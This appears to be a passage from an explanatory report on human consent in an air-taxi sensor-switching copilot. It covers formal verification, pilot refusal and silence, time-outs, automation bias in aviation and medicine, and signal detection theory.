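If the program judges three sensors by the pairwise test, the ninth error matters only when all three fail. The test never passes exactly one sensor, so if the active sensor fails and another passes, both of the others must pass, and the program can safely recommend either. When all three fail, the specification calls for no recommendation, but without the missing check the program could still propose a switch from one unreliable sensor to another. With four or more sensors, or a different test, the error could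 cause a bad switch even when a good replacement was available. Bochsler's rules for the Shuttle included the check, since they required a prediction for each combination of units before the program confirmed a suggestion.

The researchers found the ninth error while working out how to express the model's requirements as queries about the program, rather than through a failed query. At one point, an incorrectly declared variable also made properties pass that should have failed, and the researchers had to correct it before the results were meaningful.

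### From the model to the aircraft

The proof covers a model in which the pilot always answers, the software meets its contract and every message arrives on time. Within that model, no sequence of events can make the system change sensors after the pilot has disagreed. This is stronger evidence about the model than any number of simulator flights could give, but it does not prove that a real system would behave the same way.

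The program differs from the model in its basic structure. The researchers developed the two in parallel, and the program does not represent a recommended sensor, which the switching rule depends on. They could therefore translate the rule into a query only loosely, and passing the queries does not prove that the program meets the contract used in the proof. They propose to build future programs from the verified model and to keep the two consistent as either changes. Other projects have this problem too, and Hatcliff, Stewart and colleagues (2022) write of "obvious gaps" between a model with formally specified behaviour and the system that engineers deploy.

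Some of the air taxi's software is not part of the translated rules. A separate Java program calculates the differences between the sensors' positions, and the Soar rules compare those differences with the limits. If the Java program calculated a difference wrongly, the Soar rules could flag the wrong sensor even if they worked correctly. Communication between the two programs also takes time. When a command was slow to take effect, the copilot repeated it. The researchers fixed this by making the program store a copy of each command and wait.

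The queries also relied on a simplified description of the aircraft, an AW609 tilt-rotor, taken from the flight simulator. Without that description, nuXmv produced counterexamples such as an aircraft that stayed on the ground at full throttle. The researchers could reasonably exclude that case. In another counterexample, the sensors went wrong and recovered before the program had diagnosed the fault. This can happen in a city, where a GPS receiver may lose accuracy beside one building and regain it at the next gap. Queries that exclude brief faults give little assurance about how the copilot handles them.

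A later paper, Davis's *A Framework for Assuring Increasingly Autonomous Systems in Human-Machine Teams*, reports that the team proved each requirement again after adding a function that learns how early a pilot wants to be warned. Collins Aerospace (2025) has since built AGREE-Dog, an AI assistant that proposes repairs when a model fails its AGREE checks and keeps a person in the loop. The company says the tool cuts each round of checking and repair from days or weeks to minutes or hours. Repairing the model does not by itself make the program match it.

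Even a program that matched the model exactly could switch to a wrong sensor with the pilot's agreement, because "reliable" in the nine properties means only that a sensor has passed the pairwise test. Suppose the laser scanner and the inertial unit share an error, and this triggers an alert about a correct GPS. If the pilot accepts the alert, property 6 requires the switch.

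## What happens when the operator refuses or does not answer?

Under the air taxi's switching rule, the aircraft keeps using the same sensor whether the pilot answers "disagree" or doesn't answer. But a pilot who disagrees has seen the alert and judged it, perhaps by checking the map against a landmark, whereas a pilot who doesn't answer may have missed the alert, be busy with air traffic control or have fainted. The software can't distinguish between these causes of silence.

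### Refusal

A refusal can keep an aircraft on a bad sensor for the rest of the flight. Bhattacharyya and colleagues proved nine properties, and property 8 allows the active sensor to be unreliable if the pilot disagreed with the software. It does not limit the size of the error or the number of refusals. If the GPS is off by 60 metres when the pilot first refuses and by 600 metres a minute later, the property holds both times, provided the pilot is still refusing.

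In the model, a refusal lasts only one step, but a real pilot would not tolerate the same question every second. A practical system has to let a refusal stand for a while, and its designers must decide what ends it. The system could ask again when the error has grown much larger, because a pilot who accepts an error of 60 metres may not accept one of 600. It could also ask again if the sensor recovers and then fails again.

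### Silence

Ganeriwala and colleagues modeled the operator's silence as a fault. They used AMASE, an extension of the AGREE tool that lets engineers make a component misbehave and then check which requirements still hold. Here the misbehaving component was the pilot, who gave neither answer while an alert was active. Two requirements failed, properties 1 and 8. Property 1 requires the operator to respond to alerts, so silence violates it by definition.

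AMASE produced a counterexample with two steps. Levels 1 and 2 in the table are the two middle ranges of discrepancy.

| | Step 0 | Step 1 |
|---|---|---|
| Active sensor | Sensor 1 | Sensor 1 |
| Software's assessment of sensor 1 | Unreliable | Unreliable |
| Size of the discrepancy | Level 1 | Level 2 |
| Was the active sensor reliable one step earlier? | Yes | No |
| Was any reliable sensor available one step earlier? | Yes | Yes |
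| Sensor recommended one step earlier | Sensor 1 | Sensor 2 |
| Pilot's answer | None | None |
| Property 8 | Holds | Fails |

At step 0, sensor 1 has only just become unreliable, which property 8 permits. The software recommends sensor 2, and the model gives the pilot one step to reply, so the pilot's silence is not yet a fault. The pilot has still not replied by step 1, so the switching rule keeps sensor 1 while its error grows. None of property 8's three exceptions applies, because the pilot has not disagreed, sensor 1 became unreliable a step earlier, and a reliable replacement was available.

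If the operator does not answer, the aircraft behaves as it would after a refusal. But if a bad sensor then stays in use despite a good replacement, the designers can no longer be sure that somebody chose to keep it.

A late answer has the same effect as no answer until it arrives. Davis lists delayed responses among the faults the team analysed. If each step lasted one second and the pilot took eight seconds to agree, property 8 would fail for seven of those steps. Pilots often need more than one step to look at a map and decide, so a realistic version of the property would have to allow them a set time to respond.

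### The five-second time-out

If the operator does not answer within five seconds, the later copilot switches to a reliable sensor, but only "if the detected error is within a safety threshold", according to Ganeriwala and colleagues.

That condition can be read in two opposite ways. In ordinary English, an error within a threshold is a small one, so the system would act alone on small errors and leave large ones to the pilot. But elsewhere the paper uses "within the safety threshold" for an error so large that the software always gives an alert, which would mean the system acts alone only on large errors. The second reading fits the rest of the paper better and is the more sensible design, since a small error does little harm while the system waits. But an engineer working from that sentence could build the wrong system.

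The researchers did not formally verify the automatic switch, which is absent from the model they checked. They tested it only in a flight simulator, without pilot input. They report that the software changed sensors when necessary, but not how many runs they made or how often it failed.

A formal version would need a clock in the switching rule. Designers could then try to prove that a sensor with a large error never stays active for more than five seconds unless the pilot has refused the change or no reliable replacement exists. Unlike property 8, this guarantee would not depend on the pilot answering. It would still allow the aircraft to use a false position for five seconds, during which an air taxi flying at 30 metres per second covers 150 metres.

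It also matters when the clock resets. Suppose the GPS fails for four seconds beside each tower and recovers in the gaps between them. If every recovery resets the clock, the clock never reaches five seconds, and the aircraft passes the whole row of towers using a position that is intermittently false.

A pilot may also answer just too late. Suppose the pilot decides after six seconds that the GPS was right, but the system has already switched to the laser scanner. The original switching rule provides no way to switch back, because the software classifies the laser as sound and will not recommend the GPS. A system that switches when the pilot does not answer therefore needs a control for undoing the switch, which the consent rule did not need.

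### How refusals can teach the software to stay quiet

The later copilot learns when to alert through reinforcement learning, in which a program tries actions and gradually favours those that have earned rewards. For each sensor, it keeps one score for alerting and one for not alerting at level 1, and another pair for level 2.

In each learning trial, the researchers introduced a random error, and the software scored +1 if its choice matched the scripted pilot's preference and −1 if it did not. The script called for an alert whenever the error reached 9 on an abstract scale, where level 2 begins. No person took part, so the trials show that the software can learn a fixed rule but not how it would respond to real pilots.

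*Enabling Novel Collaborative Control Paradigms between Humans and Machines* (Neogi, Graydon and colleagues, 2025), a NASA review that covers the project, reports that the team ran 50 trials and that the scores settled after about 35. The result depended on the starting values, and the reviewers call the decision to stop training "more an art than a science". Unlike a script, a real pilot can press the wrong button or change preference, so training with one would probably take more trials. If a given sensor raised one alert a week, even 35 trials would take eight months.

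Mistaken refusals could undo correct learning much faster. As a simplified example, suppose the score for alerting moves a fifth of the way towards +1 each time the pilot accepts an alert and a fifth of the way towards −1 each time the pilot rejects one. After many acceptances it stands at 0.95. Three refusals in a row take it to 0.56, then 0.25, then just below zero. If the score for not alerting is zero, the software now favours not alerting. Yet all three alerts may have been right. The pilot may have rejected them because the sensor seemed sound, the error did not matter at that height, or the alert came at a busy moment. The software lowers the score in the same way whatever the reason.

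Once the software has stopped alerting, the pilot has little chance to correct it. The script in the trials also scored decisions not to alert, because it could identify the errors that deserved an alert. In flight, pilots can respond only to the alerts they receive. Some of the learning methods the team tried occasionally choose the lower-scoring action, which would produce a stray alert and give the software a chance to relearn. One of them, simulated annealing, does this less often as training continues.

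The safety range limits the harm that refusals can do, because the software must still give an alert in that range however often the pilot refuses. The researchers wrote this into the formal model as a requirement, although the model does not describe the learning. Refusals can therefore prevent alerts only at levels 1 and 2, which delays the alert if the error keeps growing. If those two levels ran from 15 to 45 metres and the GPS drifted by a metre per second, the alert would come 30 seconds later than it could have. If the error stopped growing at 40 metres, the pilot would never get an alert.

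Because each level is scored separately, the software can also learn odd preferences. One table in the paper lists a pilot who wants GPS alerts at level 1 but not at level 2, where the error is larger. Designers could prevent this by requiring that if the software gives alerts at one level, it also gives them at every higher level.

According to Neogi and colleagues, the software gave fewer false alerts when it could learn different preferences for different phases of flight. They also report that the pilot's preferences and answers influenced the decision about when to disable a sensor. A mistaken refusal could therefore affect both which alerts the pilot sees and which sensors the aircraft uses.

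### The airline rule for a colleague who does not answer

Airlines have long had a rule for crew members who do not respond. Pope (1988) calls it the two-communication rule in *Order in the Cockpit* and attributes it to United Airlines. It also appears in *Flight Crew Incapacitation*, a chapter of the International Civil Aviation Organization's manual of aviation medicine. Crew members should suspect a subtle incapacitation, in which a pilot looks well but functions poorly, if a colleague fails to respond appropriately to two spoken messages. One message is enough if it concerns a significant deviation from procedure or the planned flight path. African Pilot (2025) reports that new guidelines from IFALPA, the international federation of pilots' associations, still treat two unanswered prompts as a warning sign.

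Simulator results suggest that a trained second pilot is a strong safeguard. In a study its medical director reported in 1984, a British airline staged more than 1,300 subtle incapacitations at critical moments of simulated flights. Nothing else major went wrong in about 800 cases, and only one in 400 of those ended in a simulated crash. Crews in a simulator may expect such an event, so the chapter assumes a more pessimistic rate of one in 100 for real flights. The figures are for trained pairs of pilots and do not measure the separate effect of the two-communication rule.

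The rule's history also shows why refusal and silence need different treatment. According to Pope, most flight managers added a sentence telling the other pilot to take command if safety was about to be compromised. That works if the captain has blacked out, but it could start a fight over the controls if the captain is healthy and merely uncommunicative. For unexplained deviations by a healthy pilot, managers therefore softened the wording to say that the other pilot "shall be prepared to" take command, which lets that pilot ask further questions first.

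Taking over from an incapacitated pilot can also go wrong. Pope describes a captain who comes round with both hands still on the controls and remembers the instrument readings from before the lapse, but neither of the two messages. A pilot who looks back at the map after a time-out may be just as confused, because the aircraft's position has jumped and the alert that would explain the jump has disappeared.

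For an air taxi, the rule suggests that two unanswered alerts should raise doubts about the pilot as well as the sensor. However, a silent pilot is far more likely to be busy or to have missed the message than to be medically incapacitated. *Report on pilot incapacitation management* (Rutten, Roelen and colleagues, 2024), a study for the European regulator, cites a rate of at most 0.45 cases of incapacitation per million flight hours, although airlines do not systematically record partial incapacitation.

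When the pilot does not answer, a software copilot gets no new information and has only the comparison of sensors that produced the alert. A human colleague taking over could also look out of the window and form a separate opinion. An air taxi with a single pilot has no second pilot to alert, unlike the airliners that Rutten and colleagues examined, in which one pilot flies the cruise while the other rests. If the pilot at the controls of such an airliner were incapacitated, the aircraft's systems would have to detect this, alert the resting pilot and keep the aircraft safe until that pilot took control.

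### When an override is not a refusal

Operators can also override a machine without knowing that it has raised an alert. *Cognitive conflict in human–automation interactions* (Dehais, Causse and colleagues, 2012) showed this with a ground robot at ISAE, a French aerospace institute. Thirteen staff members experienced in operating robots sat in a closed room and steered the robot by video, trying to read messages on both sides of a target. While they were busy, an experimenter triggered a low-battery event and the robot began to drive back to base.

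To show why the robot was returning to base, the screen turned the battery icon orange above a written message, flashed the control mode twice and changed the mission display to "Back to base". The researchers had told the participants to let the robot return in this situation and had made them practise it once. But participants could still override the robot by moving the joystick, and it set off for base again when they let go.

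Nine of the 13 kept steering back to the target. All nine said afterwards that they had not noticed the low battery or the other changes, although they had 50 seconds to notice them. Eye tracking showed that none of the nine looked at the battery icon, while the other four all did.

| During the conflict | Nine who kept steering | Four who let the robot return |
|---|---|---|
| Share of viewing time spent on the video | 95% | 82% |
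| Areas of the screen looked at, on average | 3.1 | 7.8 |
| Rise in heart rate above resting level, beats per minute | 16.8 | 3.2 |

Dehais and colleagues conclude that the conflict raised stress and narrowed attention. The narrowing is clear in the data, but its cause is less clear. The nine participants had spent a growing share of their time on the video since the mission began, while the other four had scanned more of the screen from the start. No comparison group did the same task without a conflict. Some participants may already have been too absorbed in the task to see the alert, and the struggle for control may then have absorbed them further. The researchers also warn that 13 participants is a small sample.

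*Authority sharing in human-robot systems* (Mercier, Tessier and Dehais, 2010) appears to describe the same experiment, so it should not count as a second confirmation. Ten of the 14 participants persisted. Seven of those ten had looked at one or more of the three signs and still did not understand what the robot was doing. The four who understood had all looked at the battery and at least one other sign.

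The robot received the same joystick movements it would have received from someone who understood the warning and rejected it. A learning system that counted those movements as refusals would be learning from a decision nobody had made. An explicit "disagree" button gives better evidence, though a pilot can also press it without reading the alert.

Mercier and colleagues then tested a remedy on 12 other people. When the battery event occurred, the system replaced the video for four seconds with a message that the battery was failing and the robot was returning to base. Ten of the 12 gave up control at once. The other two said they had understood but thought there was enough charge to stay near the target, and they kept control for 26 and 50 seconds. With the message, people either agreed or refused knowing the reason, instead of overriding the system uninformed. The researchers did not run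 the two versions side by side, but the difference is large even for such small groups.

A slow ground robot can go without video for four seconds. A pilot flying between buildings at 30 metres per second would cover 120 metres in that time, so a cockpit version would have to interrupt something less essential than the view ahead.

### Choosing a response

A system that has received a refusal, or no answer, can respond in five main ways.

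| Response | When it helps | Main risk |
|---|---|---|
| Keep the sensor | The alert was false | A faulty sensor stays in use |
| Ask again | The operator missed the alert, or the error has grown | Delay, and another interruption for a busy operator |
| Switch after a time-out | The operator cannot answer and the alert is right | The system abandons a good sensor, or the operator does not notice the change |
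| Disable the function that depends on the sensor | Nobody knows which sensor is right | The operator loses help when it may be most needed |
| Fall back to a simpler mode | The operator is alert and able to take over | A sudden increase in work |

If the pilot refuses a switch and the system switches anyway, it breaks property 7, which protects the pilot's veto. The system can instead keep the current sensor and ask again if the error grows. It can also withdraw a function that needs an accurate position, such as automatic landing, while still using the pilot's chosen sensor for the map. This works without settling which sensor is right, but the pilot loses a function, so the system needs to tell them.

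If the operator doesn't answer, the obvious first step is to ask again, preferably in a different form. The robot operators had already failed to respond to an icon, a flashing label and a changed status line, so a fourth small signal might not have worked either. Falling back to a simpler mode is a poor choice because it gives more work to someone who has just failed to respond. In a related point about safety analysis, Neogi and colleagues say that designers who rely on a pilot to deal with a failure must allow for the pilot's response time, and may not be able to rely on the pilot at all if there isn't enough time.

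Any change the system makes by itself must also be easy to notice. Pizziol, Tessier and Dehais (2014), in *Petri net-based modelling of human–automation conflicts in aviation*, tested ten pilots in a flight simulator whose autopilot changed its own behaviour in three situations. In level flight close to the maximum speed, it began to climb to slow the aircraft, and only the display showed the change. Eight pilots did not notice, which led to a potential collision with another aircraft. When the aircraft exceeded the maximum speed, the autopilot disconnected, but the overspeed alarm suppressed the sound that normally announces a disconnection. All ten pilots noticed, but three handled it incorrectly. During a descent, the autopilot levelled off because its speed protection conflicted with the altitude the pilot had set. All ten noticed, but only one said he understood why.

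A sensor switch after a time-out could easily resemble the unnoticed climb. If the two sensors differ by 60 metres, the aircraft's symbol jumps 60 metres on a map that the pilot is probably not watching. The system should announce the switch, name the old and new sensors and offer to switch back.

Designers can also combine the responses in a fixed order. Mercier and colleagues designed a controller for the robot that does this when the human's and the machine's goals are incompatible. It first looks for a new plan that preserves both sets of goals without changing who has authority. Such a plan may include sending the operator an explanation. If the controller finds none, it may change who has authority. In their example, an operator steers too close to an obstacle and the robot temporarily takes over the steering. The controller gives up one or more goals only if changing authority also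 fails. The experiment with 12 people tested only the explanatory message.

A system built on consent would reverse the last two steps. The air taxi would first explain the problem again, then give up functions such as automatic landing. It would take the choice of sensor away from the pilot only if those measures were not enough and acting alone was justified.

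## Do operators check a machine's proposal before they agree to it?

An air-taxi pilot who answers "agree" may have compared the map with the river below, or may have pressed the button just to clear the message. The aircraft switches sensors either way, so requiring consent prevents bad switches only if pilots check proposals before approving them. Since the 1990s, researchers have tested whether people check a machine's advice, mainly by planting errors in it and counting how many people accept them.

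### What pilots want and what they catch

The 206 airline pilots in Olson and Sarter's survey preferred management by consent, but their preference moved towards management by exception under heavy workload or time pressure, or when a task was not critical. Pilots were thus more willing to give up consent when they would have had the least time to check a proposal. Automation had surprised 78.2 per cent of them at some point, and many found it too easy to override, too difficult, or both. Olson (2001), in *Identifying and Mitigating the Risks of Cockpit Automation*, reports that more than three-quarters of the override problems pilots reported came from reprogramming the automation rather than taking manual control.

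A survey can show what control pilots want, but not whether they can use it. Olson and Sarter (2001) tested this in *Management by consent in human-machine systems* by having 30 Boeing 757 pilots fly eight descents while responding to clearances (instructions from air traffic control). Each descent contained a different conflict that the pilot should have noticed and stopped.

The conflicts were of two kinds, both defined earlier in *Informed consent in distributed cognitive systems* (Olson and Sarter, 1999). In a goal conflict, the clearance itself is wrong. It may break another restriction on the flight or be impossible to follow, as when it tells the pilot to descend to an altitude above the aircraft. In an implementation conflict, the clearance is sound, but the automation does less than the pilot expects, more, or something different when carrying it out.

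The pilots often missed the conflicts and let the automation go ahead, especially under time pressure. They did particularly badly on implementation conflicts, which they were most likely to miss when the automation did more than they expected. Olson and Sarter attribute the failures to poor feedback from the system and to the pilots' difficulty predicting what it would do next.

### Why it is hard to notice that a machine has done too much

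Pilots of highly automated aircraft tend not to scan all their instruments. According to Olson, they look at particular indications to confirm that the system is doing what they expect. This works well if the automation omits an expected action, because the pilot is already looking where that action would show. But the pilot may miss an extra action, since it can show up on an instrument they aren't checking.

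For example, when a pilot enters a new landing runway into the Boeing 757's flight management computer, the computer deletes all the altitude limits stored for the descent. The designers assumed that a new runway often means landing in the opposite direction, which would make the old limits wrong. But a controller who has only moved the aircraft to a parallel runway still expects it to keep to those limits. The pilot confirms that the new runway is in the computer but often does not notice that the limits are gone.

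In one simulator study, nearly 25 per cent of the pilots who opened the computer page with the information needed to spot an error still missed it. Olson blames the layout, a clutter of similar-looking numbers. Better displays can make checking easier, but the computer can show only a small part of its data at a time, so pilots must also remember to check and remember which page to open.

Automation can also remove a reason to check, such as the one a pilot has to compare a new altitude with the current one when entering it by hand. In a 1999 simulator study that Olson describes, some pilots had a system that automatically loaded clearances into the flight computer and autopilot. They were less likely to notice the error in a clearance to "descend" to an altitude above them. When the aircraft unexpectedly climbed, they were slow to respond or responded to the wrong problem, for instance by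 looking for a fault in the autopilot.

The pilots least likely to notice the system's errors were those with 600 to 1,500 hours on their current aircraft, not those with the fewest. Olson suggests that they had forgotten some of their initial training and had not yet seen enough on the job to make up for it, but the study did not test that explanation.

A pilot could easily make the same kind of mistake with the air taxi's "agree" button. The alert is about the GPS, so a careful pilot will compare the GPS position with a landmark, see that it is wrong and agree. But agreeing also replaces the GPS with the recommended sensor, which the pilot has no particular reason to check. If the copilot program had flown on a real aircraft without checking replacement sensors, the pilot would have had to catch the kind of error that the 757 pilots missed most often.

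### The false engine fire

Automation bias leads to two kinds of error. In an error of commission, a person follows a wrong instruction or alert without checking it against other information, or despite information that contradicts it. In the air taxi, agreeing to a false alert about the GPS would be an error of this kind. In an error of omission, a person overlooks a problem, such as GPS drift, because the automation has not signaled it.

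In *Automation Bias*, Mosier, Skitka and colleagues had pilots of computerised airliners fly simulated flights in which they could make both kinds of error. Aviation Today's *Safety in Avionics* (2000) describes the best-known event, a false engine-fire message on a flight from Los Angeles to San Francisco. Before the flight, the researchers reminded the pilots that five other indicators could confirm a fire. Nearly all of them shut the engine down anyway. On a questionnaire afterwards, the same pilots said that the message alone was not enough to diagnose a fire, and that without other signs it would be safer to leave the engine running.

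Acting on a single fire warning can be reasonable if a real fire could destroy the aircraft and false warnings are rare, because the expected harm of ignoring the warning may well exceed that of losing one engine. But the pilots did not defend their action that way, and by their own standard they should have looked for other signs first. The result is therefore a reason not to treat pilots' descriptions of how they would check an alert as evidence of what they do.

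A separate experiment, also reported by Aviation Today, compared types of checklist. Among crews whose equipment automatically sensed the aircraft's condition, 75 per cent shut down an engine, compared with 25 per cent of pilots with paper checklists.

### How much checking do people add?

In *Automation*, a report for NASA, Skitka measured both kinds of error in 80 students doing a simple flight task. Each student used a joystick to keep a symbol on a moving target while watching four gauges and a map. Half of them also had a computer aid that announced events and told them what to do. Skitka's team told these students that the gauges and map were always right and that the aid was highly reliable but could be wrong. Out of 100 events, the aid failed to announce six and gave wrong instructions on another six.

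| Average per student | With the aid | Without the aid |
|---|---|---|
| Events missed, out of the six the aid did not announce | 2.44 (41%) | 0.18 (3%) |
| Wrong instructions followed, out of six | 3.92 (65%) | Not applicable |
| Correct responses, out of 100 events | 88.7 | 83.7 |

Students with the aid did better overall than those without it, but they were barely more accurate than the aid alone. Following the aid every time, and doing nothing when it was silent, would have scored 88 out of 100. The students corrected between five and six of the aid's 12 errors, but made about five mistakes of their own on the 88 events it had handled correctly.

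The aid gave correct instructions 94 per cent of the time, but the students estimated about 82 per cent on average, so overestimating the aid does not explain why they followed it either. Students who thought the aid had taken over responsibility for the monitoring made more errors of both kinds.

People might follow a wrong instruction because they don't look at the other evidence, or because they see it and give it too little weight. To separate these explanations, Skitka gave 70 other students a written scenario in which a computer reported a fire in one engine while the gauges showed the other one failing. The students made 18 choices, knowing each time how reliable each source was. They generally chose the more reliable source, and averaged 0.01 on a scale from −1 (always following the gauges) to +1 (always following the computer). A similar scenario about a car gave an average of −0.01.

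Skitka concludes that errors of commission come mostly from not looking. The pilots' questionnaire answers fit this, since the pilots knew what a proper check involved. But the students in the scenarios had both readings in front of them and nothing else to do. A pilot flying between buildings has to find the second reading before comparing the two, and rarely has a figure for how reliable either one is.

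### A second person or a warning

A second person might check what the first doesn't. Skitka tested this with 144 students, 48 working alone and the rest in pairs. In each pair, one student flew while the other watched for events and did multiplication problems, which stood in for a copilot's other duties. The pairs made no fewer errors of either kind than the students working alone. A related NASA simulation with two-pilot crews also found automation bias, but it had no solo pilots for comparison.

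A trained second pilot was a strong safeguard in the British airline's trials of subtle incapacitation, where only one of the two pilots had stopped functioning. But Olson argues that the second pilot catches relatively few of the first one's errors when both watch the same displays and understand the automation in the same way.

Skitka's experiment also tested three ways of encouraging students to check. Adding the word "Verify" to every instruction from the aid had no effect, and neither did telling students beforehand that they must verify its instructions. A third group was told this too and given an explanation of automation bias, including the two kinds of error and how to avoid them. These students followed an average of 2.59 of the six wrong instructions (43 per cent), compared with 3.84 after ordinary training. The explanation did not reduce errors of omission.

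Parasuraman and Manzey concluded in their 2010 review, *Complacency and Bias in Human Use of Automation*, that automation bias affects experts as well as novices and teams as well as individuals, and that neither training nor instructions can prevent it. They linked the bias to attention, which is scarcest when other tasks compete for it. Skitka's result does not contradict them, because a warning can reduce errors without eliminating them. More recently, *Warning people about the risk of AI error* found that a warning made people less likely to take on an AI system's bias. Its 175 participants were students classifying tissue samples for an imaginary disease, so the study is weak evidence about experienced operators under pressure.

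### Clinicians given wrong advice

Many of the recent experiments come from medicine. The review *Augmentation or erosion* (2026) identifies one by Dratsch and colleagues as the clearest estimate of the bias. Twenty-seven radiologists rated 50 mammograms, with suggestions they believed came from a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were all correct, to establish trust, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong. Inexperienced radiologists rated 79.7 per cent of mammograms correctly when the suggestion was correct, but only 19.8 per cent when it was wrong. For very experienced radiologists, the figures were 82.3 and 45.5 per cent.

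In radiography too, experience partly protected people from wrong AI feedback. In *The impact of AI feedback on the accuracy of diagnosis*, wrong feedback lowered students' accuracy by 9.6 per cent and qualified radiographers' accuracy by 4.3 per cent.

Training in AI did not fully protect physicians from its errors in a trial summarised in NEJM Clinician's *When AI Steers Clinicians Wrong*. All 44 physicians had completed a 20-hour course on AI. They worked through six fictitious cases and could consult ChatGPT, which about 70 per cent of them did. The researchers randomly assigned some of them to receive advice with serious planted errors, and that group did significantly worse. Because every participant had taken the course, the trial can't show whether they would have done even worse without it.

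Checking a proposal can mislead operators if the machine also supplies the evidence. Chanda, Wies and colleagues (2026), in *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance*, had 46 physicians answer 16 dermatology questions each. The physicians first answered alone. They then saw an AI system's answer with the sources it cited, judged whether the sources supported that answer, and could change their own. Accuracy rose from 70.8 to 82.6 per cent. The physicians corrected 110 wrong answers but changed 23 right answers to wrong ones.

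The important cases are those in which the physician was right and the AI system was wrong.

| How the physician judged the cited sources | Cases | Physician kept the right answer |
|---|---|---|
| No source supported the AI's answer | 25 | 23 (92%) |
| At least one source supported it | 23 | 8 (35%) |

These physicians looked at the sources, as the study required, and were persuaded by them of a wrong answer, so their mistakes were not the kind that Skitka described. The percentages are rough because there were only 48 cases. The causation could also partly run the other way, because a physician who found an answer convincing may have judged its sources more generously. Chanda and colleagues told the physicians to judge the sources separately from the answer, but could not ensure that they did.

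An air-taxi pilot could make the same mistake when the laser scanner and the inertial unit share an error. A conscientious pilot looks at the map, sees their two markers close together and the GPS marker far away, and agrees to the switch. But the map only shows the comparison that triggered the alert, so looking at it doesn't reveal the shared error.

The size of the effect varies a good deal between studies. *Clinicians' Trust in AI-Based Clinical Recommendations Across Controlled Primary Care–Style Clinical Vignettes* was a pilot study in which most participants were nurses. Participants reported less trust in incorrect recommendations but still accepted half of them. The same paper cites a 2025 study by Küper and colleagues, in which 223 dermatologists relied little on AI advice. The dermatologists were specialists classifying images in their own field, which may explain the difference.

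Harm from accepted errors also depends on how often the machine is wrong. *A Clinically Validated Foundation Model for Comprehensive Lung Pathology Interpretation* (2026) reports a randomised trial of an AI system for reading lung tissue, with 12 cases of harm from adopting a wrong prediction among 5,264 observations, or 0.2 per cent. The system's prediction was wrong 120 times, so about one wrong prediction in ten led to harm because a pathologist adopted it. This rate is closer to a measure of how well pathologists check predictions, while the 0.2 per cent measures the overall risk when they work with the system.

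### Software agents and the meaning of a high approval rate

Software agents that write and run code can ask their users for permission many times a day. *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, published by Anthropic, which makes the coding agent Claude Code, reports that users accepted 93 per cent of its permission prompts. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) gives a figure of 97 per cent by August 2026. The company also paid 1,053 professional testers to use the agent and replaced one prompt in each session with a clearly dangerous command. Of these testers, 143 (13.6 per cent) refused it. The refusal rate was about 17 per cent when the command appeared early in a session and about 5 per cent when it appeared after 50 or more prompts. Anthropic published these results while announcing that an automatic check would replace most prompts, so it had an interest in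 showing that manual approval works badly. The testers also worked in a test environment with none of their own projects at risk, which may have made them less careful.

The 97 per cent figure alone does not show that users are careless. Let *q* be the share of proposals that are bad, *g* the share of good proposals that a user approves and *b* the share of bad ones that the user approves. The overall approval rate is then

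*A* = (1 − *q*)*g* + *qb*.

Suppose one proposal in 100 is bad and the user approves every good one. A perfect checker (*b* = 0) approves 99 per cent of all proposals, and someone who approves everything (*b* = 1) approves 100 per cent. Because these rates differ by only one percentage point, the approval rate is almost no evidence of *b*. Anthropic notes that most prompts are probably for safe, routine commands. Its planted command is much better evidence, because it measures *b* directly.

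A low approval rate doesn't prove that operators check proposals carefully. Claude Code's users reject 39 per cent of the plans the agent presents for approval. They seem to read plans more closely than single commands, but people can reject a sound plan because they would rather do the job another way.

The same arithmetic applies to an air taxi. If 95 of 100 alerts were correct, a pilot who agreed with all of them would give the same answer as a perfect checker 95 times. Asking for the pilot's consent would be useful only if the pilot caught errors in the other five. A trial of the copilot would therefore need to include false alerts about a reliable GPS and count how often pilots rejected them. It would also need true alerts that recommend a bad replacement. Eye tracking, which Dehais and colleagues used with their robot operators, could show whether pilots looked at anything besides the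 alert before answering.

Such a trial would still leave some doubt about how pilots would behave in service. Five false alerts in an afternoon might make pilots more watchful than one a year would, or might annoy them into refusing true alerts.

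## Why do operators override alerts that are right?

A true alert and a false one usually look the same to the operator. A pilot who has seen nine false alerts about the GPS has reason to doubt the tenth, even if the tenth is right. Whether the pilot should override it depends on how often such alerts are true, how much harm would come from overriding a true alert or obeying a false one, and what else the pilot can find out. Psychologists analyse such decisions with signal detection theory, which describes how a person or a device tells real events from background noise when the evidence for the two overlaps.

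### Two thresholds

Suppose, as before, that the positions from two healthy sensors differ randomly, with a standard deviation of about 7 metres, and suppose a fault adds 20 metres to the difference. A gap of 12 metres could then come from healthy sensors or from a faulty one, so any alert threshold will produce errors.

| Alert threshold | Checks of sound sensors that give a false alert | Faults missed |
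|---|---|---|
| 10 metres | 16% | 8% |
| 15 metres | 3% | 24% |
| 20 metres | 0.5% | 50% |

Moving the threshold reduces one kind of error but increases the other. To reduce both, engineers need more accurate sensors or a better test. In the theory, a detector's sensitivity, *d*′, measures how well it can separate the two cases. It is the distance between the two averages in standard deviations, which here is 20/7, or about 2.9.

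The operator then applies a second threshold, this time to the alert. Bartlett and McCarley (2017), in *Benchmarking Aided Decision Making in a Signal Detection Task*, describe the usual model, which Robinson and Sorkin proposed in 1985. The operator weighs their own evidence after learning the machine's judgement, and needs less evidence of a fault after an alert than after silence. If a share *p* of alerts is true and the two possible mistakes are equally harmful, the operator should accept an alert when their own evidence is at least

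*β* = (1 − *p*)/*p*

times as likely with a faulty sensor as with a sound one. If half of all alerts are true, *β* is 1, and any evidence that leans towards a fault is enough. If one alert in ten is true, *β* is 9.

### Why most alerts about rare faults are false

The share of alerts that are true depends on how common faults are as well as on the detector. Suppose a detector catches 99 per cent of faults and wrongly flags 1 per cent of sound readings. The table shows what happens in 100,000 checks.

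| | Sensor faulty in 1 check in 1,000 | Sensor faulty in 1 check in 100 |
|---|---|---|
| Faults | 100 | 1,000 |
| True alerts | 99 | 990 |
| False alerts | 999 | 990 |
| Share of alerts that are true | 9% | 50% |
| Missed faults | 1 | 10 |

The detector is the same in both columns, but faults are so rare in the first that false alerts from just 1 per cent of sound readings outnumber them ten to one. To make 90 per cent of alerts true there, engineers would have to cut the false-alert rate from one in 100 sound readings to about one in 9,000. Getty, Swets and colleagues (1995) note in *System Operator Response to Warnings of Danger* that even very sensitive detectors with very strict thresholds often give mostly false warnings.

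An operator who knows only that 9 per cent of alerts are true should usually override them. The rule *pF* > (1 − *p*)*S* favours agreeing with an alert only if keeping a faulty sensor would do more than ten times the harm of abandoning a sound one. An operator who follows this rule will override the true alerts along with the false ones.

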